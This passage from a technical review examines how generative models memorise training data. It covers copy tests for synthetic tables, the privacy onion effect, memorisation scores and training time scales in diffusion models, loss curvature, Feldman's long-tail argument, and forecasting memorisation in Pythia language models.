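The usual remedy is to compute the same ratios for held-out rows, which the model never saw, and compare them with the ratios for training rows. Only a difference between the two suggests a leak, according to *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025). Fang and colleagues did not make this comparison for the ratio, but they reported another measure, the share of generated rows that are closer to a training row than to any held-out row. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) explains that when the two sets are equally large, a share near 50% means the generated rows are no closer to the training data than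 to new data. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) points out that if the training set is larger, chance alone would put the share above 50%.

For TabDDPM, the share was 49.1% on Default, 51.4% on Shoppers and 51.6% on Adult. The Adult figure implies that about 3% of the rows generated for that dataset are real copies, not 31%. This assumes that the two sets are equally large, that real copies are always closer to a training row, and that other generated rows are equally likely to be closer to either set.

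The mismatch is even larger on Wilt, a small dataset of satellite measurements of vegetation. There the ratio test counted 98.5% of the generated rows as copies, but only 52.5% were closer to a training row. The rescaling step could be responsible, because it sets the smallest numerical distance to zero. If the program does this separately for each generated row, the nearest training row will count as an exact match whenever its categories match too. That would happen often on Wilt, because nearly all of its rows have the same value in the only categorical column.

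A share near 50% does not prove safety either, since a few exactly copied rows would hardly change it. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) treats both measures only as proxies for privacy risk. *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (2026) found that neither was reliable on its own, and that another distance-based measure often indicated high risk when an attack using the model's internals found none. Still, the low figures make it implausible that a third of the rows generated for Adult are leaks.

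### How removal affects the test

Removing rows can also change the result of the ratio test. Suppose a generated row is at distances 1, 5 and 6 from its three nearest training rows. The ratio is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, so the row counts as a copy. Deleting the nearest training row changes the ratio to 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, so the same generated row no longer counts as a copy, even though it is just as similar to the deleted row as before.

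Deleting the second-nearest row has the opposite effect. For distances of 2, 5 and 7, it lowers the ratio from 0.40 to 0.29, which adds a copy to the count. Random removal both adds and subtracts copies, and these changes partly cancel out. Removing the most-copied rows mainly subtracts copies, so comparing it with random removal does not correct for the problem.

The effect could be large. Suppose the most-copied tenth of the rows consistently accounts for half of the copies, or about 15.7 of the 31.33 percentage points. After those rows are removed, the outputs that used to match them would be compared with their next two nearest neighbours. If a third of those outputs still counted as copies, the total would be about 21% even if the model had not changed, which is close to the 19.35% measured after retraining.

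One could separate this effect from a real reduction in copying by scoring the original model's outputs against the reduced table, or the new model's outputs against the full table. The study includes neither check. The second matters most to the people whose records were removed, because it would show whether the new model can still reproduce those records from similar ones.

### The privacy onion effect

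Removing risky records can also put other records at risk. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) showed this in image classifiers using a membership inference attack, which is an attempt to infer whether a given record was in a model's training data.

Like Feldman and Zhang's method, the attack trains many models on random subsets of the data, in this case halves. It then checks whether a new model's confidence on an image is closer to that of the models trained with the image or those trained without it. An image is exposed if the two groups' confidence on it is easy to tell apart. Being exposed is close to having a high memorisation score, but different from having a high copy count.

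Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 small classifiers on CIFAR-10, measured how often the attack succeeded on each of the 50,000 images, and removed the 5,000 on which it succeeded most often. They repeated the procedure on the remaining 45,000. The table gives the share of training images that the attack correctly identified when it mistook only one in 10,000 left-out images for training images.

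| Images attacked | Share identified |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, original models | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 least exposed, original models | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, models retrained without the other 5,000 | 0.6% |

The last two figures differ because exposure is not a fixed property of each image. The remaining images became about six times as easy to identify as expected. A similar effect appeared on CIFAR-100, which has more categories. Carlini and colleagues compare it to peeling an onion, since removing one layer of unusual images exposes another.

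They ruled out several other explanations on CIFAR-10:

- Noise in the ranking. They scored the images with two separate sets of 100,000 models, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9998. Of the 5,000 most exposed images, 4,974 were the same.
- A smaller training set. Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack's success almost unchanged.
- Freed capacity. If the model had room to memorise only so many images, filling the gap with other strange images should have protected the rest. Adding 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels did not.
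- Duplicates. The effect remained after they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the dataset.
- Removing everything at once. Removing 100 images at a time and recalculating the scores after each of 50 rounds gave almost the same result.

This seems to happen because similar images lower each other's memorisation scores. In the eight-model example, deleting C, the edited copy of news report B, would raise B's memorisation score from 0.35 to 0.6. Carlini and colleagues found that unusual images can have this effect on each other without being duplicates.

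They took the ten images whose exposure had risen most, excluding those with duplicates. They measured exposure by the attack's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing 25 images, chosen separately for each target for their effect on it, raised the advantage by 0.22, more than half of that increase. For ten random targets, removing 25 chosen images raised it only from 0.34 to 0.42. Hiding is therefore mostly a local effect among a few unusual neighbours, which also explains why the unrelated CIFAR-100 images offered no protection.

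People who learn that their records are exposed are the most likely to use their right to have their data deleted, and deleting it may expose someone else. An attacker could even request deletions chosen to expose a particular person. Even a correct audit of a model applies only to the exact dataset the model was trained on.

Similarly, *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that retraining a generative language model without certain email addresses could make other addresses extractable. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) reports that unlearning does not avoid this problem. It describes tests in which two recent unlearning methods increased leakage for more than half of the remaining records. It also describes an experiment that protected exposed records by adding noise and reweighting them instead of removing them. Risk fell for both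 the exposed records and the rest, with no visible sign that it had moved between them.

### Why copying stopped falling

On Adult, removing the 20% most-copied rows gave a copying rate of 19.86%, no lower than the 19.35% from removing 10%. An onion effect could explain this, if removing the second tenth exposed as many rows to copying as it eliminated. The ratio test makes this effect especially likely, because a generated row close to two similar training rows can start to count as a copy once one of them is removed.

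But the half-point difference may not need explaining, because it is well within the variation between runs. The copying rate after random removal also rose, by 1.28 points, when removal increased from 10% to 20%. The ranking's advantage over random removal therefore grew slightly, from 7.00 points to 7.77.

The benefit may also level off for simpler reasons. If the copy counts come from one set of generated rows as large as the training set, most rows outside the top few percent have been copied once or not at all, so the second tenth would consist largely of rows that happened to be copied once. The model also has to replace the copies it used to generate, and some of the replacements will copy other rows, just as removing phrase A made phrase B more common in the ten-record example. Finally, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al.) found that copying begins earlier in training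 when the dataset is smaller, so cutting the table by a fifth may have undone some of the gain.

Carlini and colleagues could detect an onion effect because their scores contained almost no noise and they knew how exposed the remaining images had been before the removal. The same comparison using copy counts from a single sample would find an onion effect even where there was none. Rows at the bottom of the ranking are there partly by chance, and some of them would be copied in a fresh sample even if no other rows had been removed. Generating 50 times as many rows would largely solve this problem, since the average training row in Adult would then have about 16 copies instead of 0.3.

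## Withholding images, and watching loss curvature during training

Copy counts depend on which samples a model generates, so they can miss a record that the model has learned individually but seldom reproduces. In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams looked for such records by withholding images from training and measuring how much less probable they became. This takes many training runs, so other researchers have looked for signs of memorisation measurable during a single run, such as the curvature of the loss.

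### Scoring images by their change in probability

Van den Burg and Williams calculate the memorisation score from an image's log-probability:

log P(x) when trained with x − log P(x) when trained without x

where P(x) is the probability density that the model gives to the image, averaged over training runs. A score of 10 means that training on the image made it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely.

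They estimate the scores by cross-validation, splitting the dataset into ten random parts and training ten models that each leave out a different part. They repeat this for ten different splits, so of the 100 models, 90 trained on any given image and ten did not. As with Feldman and Zhang's random subsets, they use the same models to score every image.

The estimator could make some images look memorised when they are not, because it averages probabilities before taking the logarithm. If an image's log-probability varies by tens or hundreds between models, the highest value largely determines the average. The highest of 90 values tends to exceed the highest of ten, even if training on the image has no effect. If the log-probabilities were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 between models, such an image would score about 44 on average.

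The experiments used variational autoencoders, which TVAE adapts for tabular data. On CIFAR-10, the median score was 97, and the images shown in the paper have scores from about −180 to about 900. Some of the high-scoring images look odd, but others look much like the low-scoring ones.

In a model trained on 162,770 photographs from CelebA, a collection of pictures of celebrities, many of the most memorised images had ordinary probabilities rather than the low ones expected of outliers. Van den Burg and Williams counted photographs with the top 5% of memorisation scores as highly memorised. About four fifths of the least probable photographs fell into this group, but more than half of the group had log-probabilities in the central 90% of the range.

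High scores occurred even without overfitting. The usual sign of overfitting is a gap between the loss on training data and the loss on held-out data. On handwritten digits, the highest scores were already large before this gap appeared. With a learning rate ten times lower, no gap appeared, yet one image still scored about 80. Its log-probability was −178 when it was left out of training and −97 when it was included, and −97 is about average for images of the same digit. A few images can score very high even when the gap is small, because a small gap only rules out a high average score. Van den Burg and Williams conclude that stopping training early would not fully solve the problem.

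Nearest-neighbour checks missed many of these images too. For each CelebA training image, van den Burg and Williams divided the distance to the nearest held-out image by the distance to the nearest generated image. A ratio above 1 suggests copying, but the ratios were not strongly correlated with the memorisation scores. The ratio varies with the samples drawn and depends on pixel distance, which is a poor measure of similarity. Even a perfect distance measure would not make the ratios agree with the scores, because a model can depend heavily on a training image in a region where it rarely generates samples.

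Differentially private training would limit the scores directly. It guarantees that no single record can change the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. With ε set to 8, no image could score above 8. Low measured scores, however, do not prove that a model is differentially private.

### When diffusion models start to copy

Stopping training early looks more promising for diffusion models, at least for preventing copies. Bonnaire et al. trained models with four million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs from CelebA. At intervals they generated 10,000 images, measured their quality, and counted copies with the distance ratio test. They found two separate time scales, one for image quality and one for copying.

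Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps (the generalisation time), regardless of how many photographs were in the training set. Copying began later, after about 300 steps per photograph. By these figures, a model trained on 1,000 photographs would start copying at around 300,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 at around three million. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would begin before image quality stopped improving.

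Larger datasets delay copying even when models train on each photograph equally often. Bonnaire et al. also trained models on the entire dataset at every step, so after a given number of steps every model had trained on each of its photographs the same number of times. The memorisation time still grew in proportion to the number of photographs.

They attribute this to neural networks learning smooth functions before irregular ones. The function that exactly minimises the denoising loss must change abruptly between training images. A smooth approximation to it is almost the same for any large sample of faces, and a model that has learned only this approximation produces new faces. The model learns the abrupt changes, which are specific to the training images, much later. Bonnaire et al. derived the same two time scales mathematically for a simplified network that trains only its last layer.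 They also found that doubling a network's width roughly halves both times, and that a large enough dataset prevents memorisation altogether because the network cannot represent so many abrupt changes.

The window between learning and memorisation can close if the data are hard to learn. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained models on 36-pixel black-and-white images divided into groups of pixels. The rule was that every group had to contain an even number of black pixels. Models learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. The rule hardly affected the memorisation time, which was about 35 · N^1.14 steps for N images, or roughly 460,000 steps for 4,096. For groups of six, models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images started copying them before they could learn the rule, while models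 trained on 4,096 or more learned it. GPT-style models had the same two time scales.

In Bonnaire et al.'s experiments, a gap between training and test loss appeared before copying began, whereas van den Burg and Williams found high memorisation scores before any gap. These results are compatible because an image can become e⁸⁰ times as likely and still be far too unlikely to appear among 10,000 samples.

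### Input loss curvature

Counting copies means generating thousands of images at every checkpoint. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested a measure that needs no generated images. Input loss curvature describes how sharply the loss on an image bends when the pixels change slightly. In symbols, it is

Curv(x) = E[ Σᵢⱼ (∂²ℓ / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)² ]

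where ℓ is the denoising loss on image x, i and j run over all its pixel values, and E is the average over training runs. The influence function also uses second derivatives of the loss, but with respect to the model's parameters rather than the pixels.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and changing them by a and b raises the loss by 3a² + b². The second derivatives are 6 and 2, and the mixed ones are zero. The curvature is the sum of their squares, 36 + 4 = 40. If a model has learned an image individually, it may denoise that image much better than slightly different ones. The loss then has a narrow dip around the image, so the curvature is high there.

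A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values and therefore about 151 million second derivatives, so a program has to estimate the total from random directions. In their additional ImageNet experiments, Sule and colleagues estimated the trace, a simpler quantity that adds up the second derivatives for each pixel without squaring them. In the two-pixel example, the trace is 8. The trace can be small even when the curvature is large, because upward and downward bends cancel out. With second derivatives of 6 and −6, the trace would be 0 and the curvature would be 72.

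Sule and colleagues trained diffusion models on small sets of images from CelebA and ImageNet. During training, the average loss curvature over the training images rose along with the copying rate. But it was already rising before copying began, so a rise alone does not show when copying starts.

The average curvature over validation images was more informative. On CelebA, it stayed close to the training curvature until about when copying accelerated, then separated from it. This happened with both 128 and 10,240 photographs. On ImageNet, the validation curvature fell, then began to rise once the models were copying heavily.

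On ImageNet, the validation loss fell throughout training, so it gave no such warning. Bonnaire and colleagues did see the test loss rise, but they measured it at a single low noise level. Sule and colleagues averaged over all noise levels, which may have hidden a rise at the low ones.

The paper's main text reports that copying on ImageNet reached 100% within a million steps for every training set smaller than 4,096 images. Its appendix gives much lower rates for several of them:

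| Training images | Sustained copying begins (step) | Steps per image | Copying rate later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,000 | 23 | 99.8% at 150,000 steps |
| 256 | 5,000 | 20 | 95.5% at 200,000 steps |
| 512 | 7,000 | 14 | 85.0% at 2 million steps |
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 20 | 19.9% at 2 million steps |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | 49 | 0.57% at its peak |
| 4,096 | Never | | 0.03% at one checkpoint |

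For training sets of up to 1,024 images, copying begins after roughly the same number of steps per image, as Bonnaire et al. would predict. That number is about a fifteenth of theirs, probably in part because Sule and colleagues used Adam, a training algorithm that usually needs far fewer steps.

### A stopping signal that comes late

Sule and colleagues suggest using the relative gap between the two averages to decide when to stop training:

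|training curvature − validation curvature| ÷ training curvature

A developer could stop training when the gap passes a threshold, though the paper does not establish one that works across datasets. A developer could instead stop at the gap's first peak, but can't recognise a peak until the gap has begun to fall. On ImageNet, the peak came at around 100,000 steps, and the authors acknowledge that copying was already high by then. The model with 128 images had started copying at 3,000 steps. For small datasets, the authors suggest that the slope of the validation loss with respect to the pixels might give a better signal.

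The gap describes the model as a whole. On CelebA with 128 photographs, the model eventually reproduced every one, some much more often than others, but a photograph's curvature did not predict how often it was reproduced. Average curvature can track copying over time even if individual curvatures are a poor guide to which images are copied most. Suppose two images have curvatures of 2 and 3 before copying begins. Later, the first has a curvature of 20 and 50 copies, and the second has a curvature of 30 and 10 copies. Average curvature and copying have risen together, but the image with the higher curvature has fewer copies.

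Curvature may still help to distinguish copied images from uncopied ones. On ImageNet, the images that a model copied at a given checkpoint generally had a higher average trace than the rest, though the difference varied with the checkpoint and dataset size. This weakly supports using curvature in a filter like DynamicCut, which has to select individual records to remove.

### Why the bound cannot rank images

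Since curvature does not predict copy counts, Sule and colleagues related it to the effect of withholding an image. They define an image's memorisation as the expected change in its log-probability when the image is withheld, which is almost exactly van den Burg and Williams's score. Log-probabilities are hard to calculate for diffusion models, so the main proof concerns M, the memorisation score of an image x with loss in place of log-probability.

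The proof uses the training image nearest to x, here called y, at a distance d from it. The model trained without x has still trained on y, so its loss at y should be low and nearly flat. Moving from y to x can then raise the loss by much only if the distance is large or the loss bends sharply. This limits how badly the model can do on x without having seen it. Leaving out a small term for the slope at y, the result is

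|M| ≤ C + (3/2) · κ · d² + (2/3) · ρ · d³

Here κ is the curvature at x in the model trained without x, and ρ limits how fast the second derivatives can change. The formula fits the intuition that withholding an image matters most when the training set contains nothing similar.

The difficulty is C, which limits the difference between the full model's loss on x and the other model's loss on y. Sule and colleagues can guarantee only that C is at most proportional to the number of training images. Suppose C is 100, and the curvature terms are 0.2 for one image and 0.8 for another. The bounds on their effects are then 100.2 and 100.8, so either image could have the larger effect. Even if C were zero, the image with the higher bound could have the smaller effect, because an upper bound only rules out values above it.

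The formula wouldn't avoid retraining either, since κ comes from a model trained without the image. The proof also has a gap: it replaces the size of the matrix of second derivatives with its square, which is valid only if the size is at least 1. Sule and colleagues themselves call the bound a plausibility argument that depends on many assumptions. They add that the error from converting losses to log-probabilities might outweigh the curvature term.

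### Training without the ten most-copied images

Retraining without each image separately would have taken too much compute, so Sule and colleagues removed the ten most-copied images together and retrained. They did this for the ImageNet sets of 128 and 1,024 images. Throughout training, they compared the two models' losses on each of the ten images and measured the loss curvature at those images in the model trained without them.

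The full model's loss on the ten images quickly fell below that of the model trained without them. The difference then levelled off and later widened again as copying became heavy. The curvature in the model trained without the images roughly followed these changes until the end of training, when it began to rise while the difference in loss kept growing. Sule and colleagues conclude that this relationship no longer holds in heavily overfitted models.

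This is limited evidence for the bound. Two quantities can follow similar curves because both depend on how long the model has trained. Testing whether curvature ranks images correctly would require comparing many images at the same step and checking whether those with higher curvature also have larger differences in loss. Ten images are too few for this, and these are too similar because they were all chosen for their high copy counts. They were also removed together, so none could compensate for another's absence, and the measured effects may differ from those of removing each one alone.

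The models trained without the ten images copied less by the end and had lower training curvature throughout. Sule and colleagues take this as a reason to remove the most memorised images. But they did not test removing ten random images for comparison. Also, as with table rows, deleting the most-copied records can lower the measured copying rate even if the model is unchanged.

### The argument that rare examples must be memorised

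Van den Burg and Williams based their score on a definition for classifiers from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). A classifier has memorised an example's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on the example but would probably get it wrong otherwise. Feldman argued that accurate classifiers have to memorise the labels of rare examples.

Suppose the training set contains n photographs, and exactly one shows a kingfisher seen from below. Such photographs might make up about 1/n of all photographs, in which case a test set of similar size will probably contain more of them. Or they might be so rare that the classifier will never be given another. Remembering the label helps only in the first case, but one photograph isn't enough to tell which case applies. To memorise the useful examples, a classifier therefore has to memorise the useless ones too.

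How much this matters depends on how many such examples there are. Many real datasets have a long tail, meaning that a few types of example are common and many are rare. Feldman analysed a case with 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. A classifier that failed to fit these would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable rate is around 15%.

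The same logic can apply to mislabelled examples. If an example is the only one of its type, the label it was given is the best prediction available to the classifier. If the training set contains many similar examples with the correct label, memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that experiments on images and text have supported Feldman's theory, but that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, proposing that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. Neither Feldman's proof nor this extension shows that a generative model will reproduce its rare examples.

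### Typical examples come out first

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* that generative models reproduce typical examples before rare ones. They generated strings from an artificial grammar so they would know exactly how typical each example was.

The grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with a pair. In a small version, the starting symbol becomes "df" with probability 0.6, "dd" with 0.3 or "fd" with 0.1. Each letter then becomes one of three other pairs, all equally likely. A "d" might become "hh" and an "f" might become "ig", so "df" could become "hhig". A string that comes from "df" is six times as likely as one that comes from "fd".

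The real experiments used four rounds of replacement, which produced strings of 16 symbols. Each level had six possible symbols, and each symbol could be replaced by any of four pairs. In one round, some pairs were more likely than others. The grammar allows about 6.4 billion strings, and the models trained on 20,000 of them with no repeats, so a model that had learned only the rules would almost never produce a training string.

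At each checkpoint, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings appeared for the first time. On average, the more probable a training string was under the grammar, the earlier the models copied it. The training data contained no exact duplicates, so duplication cannot explain this. Their explanation is that probable strings consist of parts that occur in many other training strings, so the model has been trained on those parts more often.

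The models also began to reuse parts of training strings before they copied whole ones. To separate reuse from chance, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues calculated

λ = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

for the eight-symbol halves of generated strings. The observed share is the proportion of generated halves that occur in the training data, and the expected share is the proportion that would occur there by chance. If these are 60% and 20%, λ is 0.5. It rose before any whole copies appeared, and it rose fastest for the most common rules. For a time, the models produced common parts more often than the grammar does and rare ones less often.

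They found a similar pattern in 10,000 CelebA photographs, estimating how typical each one was from 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick. The model copied photographs with common combinations of attributes earlier in training than those with less common ones. The distance ratio test is, if anything, biased against this finding, because a typical face tends to have close neighbours, which make a copy harder to detect.

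Datasets with more rare strings also took longer to memorise. This fits Sule and colleagues' results with 10,240 images, where the copying rate ended at about 23% for faces and close to 0% for the more varied ImageNet pictures. However, the two image sets also differed in colour and resolution.

The pattern in the grammar held except when the uneven probabilities were in the first round of replacement, which shapes the whole string. In that case, common strings did not come out earlier. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the models do not represent this level of the grammar, or that the checkpoints were too far apart to detect a difference. The exception matters for the comparison with Feldman because his rare types are more like rare kinds of whole example than rare details.

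### Two measures of memorisation

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues present their result as settling whether typical or rare examples are memorised first, but it does so only for first copies. Feldman defines memorisation by what changes when an example is missing, and this experiment did not withhold any strings.

The two measures can rank the same strings in opposite orders. Suppose a model copies a random training string half the time and follows the grammar the other half. If the second round has the uneven probabilities, proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the most common strings are 16 times as likely under the grammar as the rarest. The model copies every training string equally often, but if a string were missing from the training data, the model could produce it only by following the grammar, which is less likely for a rare string. By van den Burg and Williams's formula, the most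 common training strings therefore score about 11.4 and the rarest about 14.2. If the model instead copied the common strings twice as often as the rare ones, the common strings would rank first by the other measure but still have lower scores by this formula.

The time of the first copy also depends on both what a model has stored and how often the model generates it. A string that the model produces once in a million samples will usually be absent from a set of 100,000, even if the model has learned it perfectly.

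López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, measure storage separately. They give an image to a diffusion model's denoiser at a fixed noise level, then repeatedly feed the output back in, typically for 50 iterations. If the result stays close to the original image, the model retains the image at that noise level. The image's critical scale is the highest noise level at which the model retains it.

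They calculated that, for an ideal denoiser, an image that makes up a small share θ of the data and whose only neighbour is at distance d has a critical scale of approximately d ÷ √(2 log(1/θ)). Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale, but going from one copy to two in a set of 10,000 raises it by only about 4%. An isolated image should therefore be easy for the model to retain even if the training set contains few copies of it.

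They tested this by adding images from four sources to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with one to 32 copies of each. They trained two models with different added images and kept a third group of images out of both. An image counted as retained if its critical scale was higher than that of 95% of the left-out images from the same source. They also generated 100,000 samples from each model and searched them for copies.

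| Added images, from most to least typical | Copies needed to appear in samples | Copies needed to be retained | Share retained among images that never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 photographs | About 8 | 8 | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs of other things | About 8 | 8 | 22.0% |
| House-number digits | About 8 | 4 | 48.6% |
| Coloured handwritten digits | About 8 | 1 | 88.2% |

The models retained the most unusual images after training on a single copy, but did not generate them until the training set contained about eight copies. López Amado and colleagues explain that retention depends on both an image's distance from the others and its number of copies, while generation depends only on how much probability the model gives the image. Feldman's view therefore fits what these models retained. Images from all four sources needed about eight copies before the models generated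 them, so the samples did not favour typical images. However, the experiment used only finished models, so it could not show which images a model begins to generate first.

A model can leak a training image that it would almost never generate unprompted. López Amado and colleagues took images that Stable Diffusion was known to have memorised, covered a quarter of each, and had the model fill in the gap without a caption. It would not be feasible to find these images by generating without a caption, but the model reconstructed the missing quarter most accurately for the images it retained most strongly without their captions. Someone who already has part of such an image might therefore recover the rest.

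## Predicting early which texts a language model will memorise

If developers could tell early in training which texts a model will memorise, they could remove those texts or stop the run before spending most of the money. Early signals only weakly predicted which table rows a model would copy, and loss curvature did not predict which photographs a model would reproduce most often. Early prediction is easier to study in language models because the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models all trained on the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI published that order along with checkpoints from throughout training.

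### Small models and early checkpoints as forecasts

Biderman and colleagues tried predicting that a large model will memorise whatever a model trained with less compute, either a smaller Pythia model or an early checkpoint of the large one, has already memorised. They applied their exact-match test, with its 32-token prompt and 32-token continuation, only to the start of each 2,048-token sequence, because running all the training data through seven checkpoints would have taken more compute than the training itself.

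They judged the forecasts by precision, the share of flagged texts that the final model memorises, and recall, the share of the final model's memorised texts that the forecast flagged. The table gives some of their results for the 12-billion-parameter model. The compute shares assume that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Source of the forecast | Share of the final run's compute | Precision | Recall |
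|---|---|---|---|
| 70-million model, fully trained | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 1-billion model, fully trained | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 12-billion model, first checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8-billion model, fully trained | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9-billion model, fully trained | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12-billion model, fourth checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12-billion model, sixth checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

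Precision is high throughout, so a text memorised by a model that took less compute to train will probably be memorised by the final model too. The problem is recall: out of 100 texts that the final model will memorise, the first checkpoint identifies only 50, and it wrongly flags four or five others. The checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences, which the model had already seen by then, so it had trained on the 50 texts that the checkpoint missed.

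Biderman and colleagues considered this insufficient because the two kinds of error have very different consequences. After a false alarm, a developer abandons a cheap trial model that was fine. After a miss, the developer pays for the full training run and ends up with a model that can leak the text. They concluded that a small model's failure to memorise a text does not guarantee that a larger one won't memorise it. An early draft had reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, and they corrected the numbers and revised their conclusions.

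They also worked out which trial model to train on a fixed compute budget. Below about 1% of the final run's compute, a larger model stopped early gave better recall than a smaller one trained for longer. Above about 10%, the smallest model that could use the whole budget did best. They advise placing sensitive texts near the start of the trial model's training data so that the forecast covers them.

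The texts that these predictions miss probably include a disproportionate number of rare ones. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* sorts the texts that Pythia reproduces into three groups: "recited" texts, which have at least six copies in the training data, "reconstructed" texts, which follow a simple pattern such as counting, and "recollected" texts, which are the rest. Recollected texts made up 4.49% of what the 70-million-parameter model memorised and 11.34% of what the 12-billion-parameter model did. Their share also grew during most of the large model's training. A small model or an early checkpoint is therefore least informative about rare texts, which are likely to include much of the private information that would worry a developer.

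### Splitting up the change in loss

The exact-match test also discards a lot of information, because a model can learn most of a passage long before it gets all 32 tokens right.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for earlier signs in the way each training step changes the loss on a text. A step updates the model's parameters using a batch of training examples. AdamW, the algorithm that trained Pythia, adds up the gradients of the examples and rescales the total for each parameter by the typical size of its recent gradients. It also adds momentum, which carries over some of the previous updates, and weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. Because the update is a sum, the change it causes in the loss on any text x can be split in the same way:

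change in loss on x = contributions of the examples in the batch + contribution of momentum + contribution of weight decay

Each contribution is the product of three factors:

contribution = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

- Sensitivity is the size of the gradient of the loss on x, or how strongly that loss reacts when the parameters move. The gradient changes during the step, so the formula uses its average along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones, which makes the split exact.
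- Update size is how far this part of the update moves the parameters.
- Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the loss on x fastest. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if the update has no effect on x, and −1 if it raises the loss as fast as possible.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the averaged gradient for text x is (3, 4), so the sensitivity is 5. The batch contains x and two other examples, and there is no momentum. The algorithm subtracts each of these parts from the parameters:

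| Part of the update | Amount subtracted | Update size | Alignment | Change in loss on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text x itself | (0.04, 0.03) | 0.05 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| Example B | (0.08, −0.06) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Example C | (0.03, −0.04) | 0.05 | −0.28 | +0.07 |
| Weight decay | (−0.02, 0) | 0.02 | −0.60 | +0.06 |

The loss on x falls by 0.11. Example B moves the parameters the most but has no effect on x. Example C and weight decay undo more than half of the improvement from training on x. A text's alignment with its own update is usually below 1 because AdamW scales each parameter's update differently.

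These contributions always add up to the whole change, unlike the effects of removing records one at a time. But they describe only what happened during one step, not how the finished model would have behaved without example C.

Pythia's published checkpoints lack the running averages that AdamW keeps, so Eichin and colleagues had to approximate the optimiser's updates by leaving out momentum and estimating the rescaling from 256 other sequences. At each checkpoint, they added the texts to a batch from the end of the training data and simulated one step, rather than tracking when each text actually occurred in training. The results show what the model would have learned from a text at that checkpoint.

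### Why some memorised texts need repetition

The main experiments used Pythia-1B and 128 texts, in four groups of 32. Two groups contain texts that the final model memorised, one for texts with more than five copies in the training data (recited) and the other for texts with up to five (recollected). The other two groups cover the same ranges of copies but contain texts that the model did not memorise. Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repetitive passages.

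Memorised texts aligned more strongly with their own updates than unmemorised texts did. For most of training, this self-alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the unmemorised groups. The model therefore learned more from each occurrence of a text that it ended up memorising.

From step 256 until the end of training, the recited texts' alignment with updates from other training data was negative and kept falling. Weight decay also worked against them. Both effects were concentrated in the lower layers, where the loss was also most sensitive to changes. For recollected texts, the alignment with updates from other data stayed near zero.

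This may explain why one group needs repetition and the other doesn't. Suppose each occurrence of a text lowers its loss by 1, and updates from other data undo half of the remaining gain every 10,000 steps. If the text occurs once, at step 10,000 of 143,000, almost none of the gain is left at the end. If it occurs every 10,000 steps, the gain settles between 1 and 2. A rare text whose gain lies in a direction that other updates don't affect keeps its full gain of 1 after a single occurrence.

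The explanation fits the measurements, but cause and effect could be reversed. Once the loss on a heavily repeated text has stopped falling, something must be cancelling out the effect of its copies. Negative alignment with other data could therefore result from the repetition, rather than being the reason the text must be repeated to be memorised. The repeated texts that the model did not memorise had no negative alignment, but they may have had far fewer copies than the recited ones. Rare texts are also subject to a selection effect, because any that the model learned and then lost would be in the unmemorised group. A better test would insert the same texts with different numbers of copies.

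It is also unclear how rare the recollected texts are. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that 94% of the sequences memorised by the 6.9-billion-parameter model occur at least once in every five million examples, or about 29 times in a full training run. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* notes that recollected natural language often consists of legal or religious texts, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions. The count of copies includes only exact matches, but near-duplicates can reinforce a passage almost as much.

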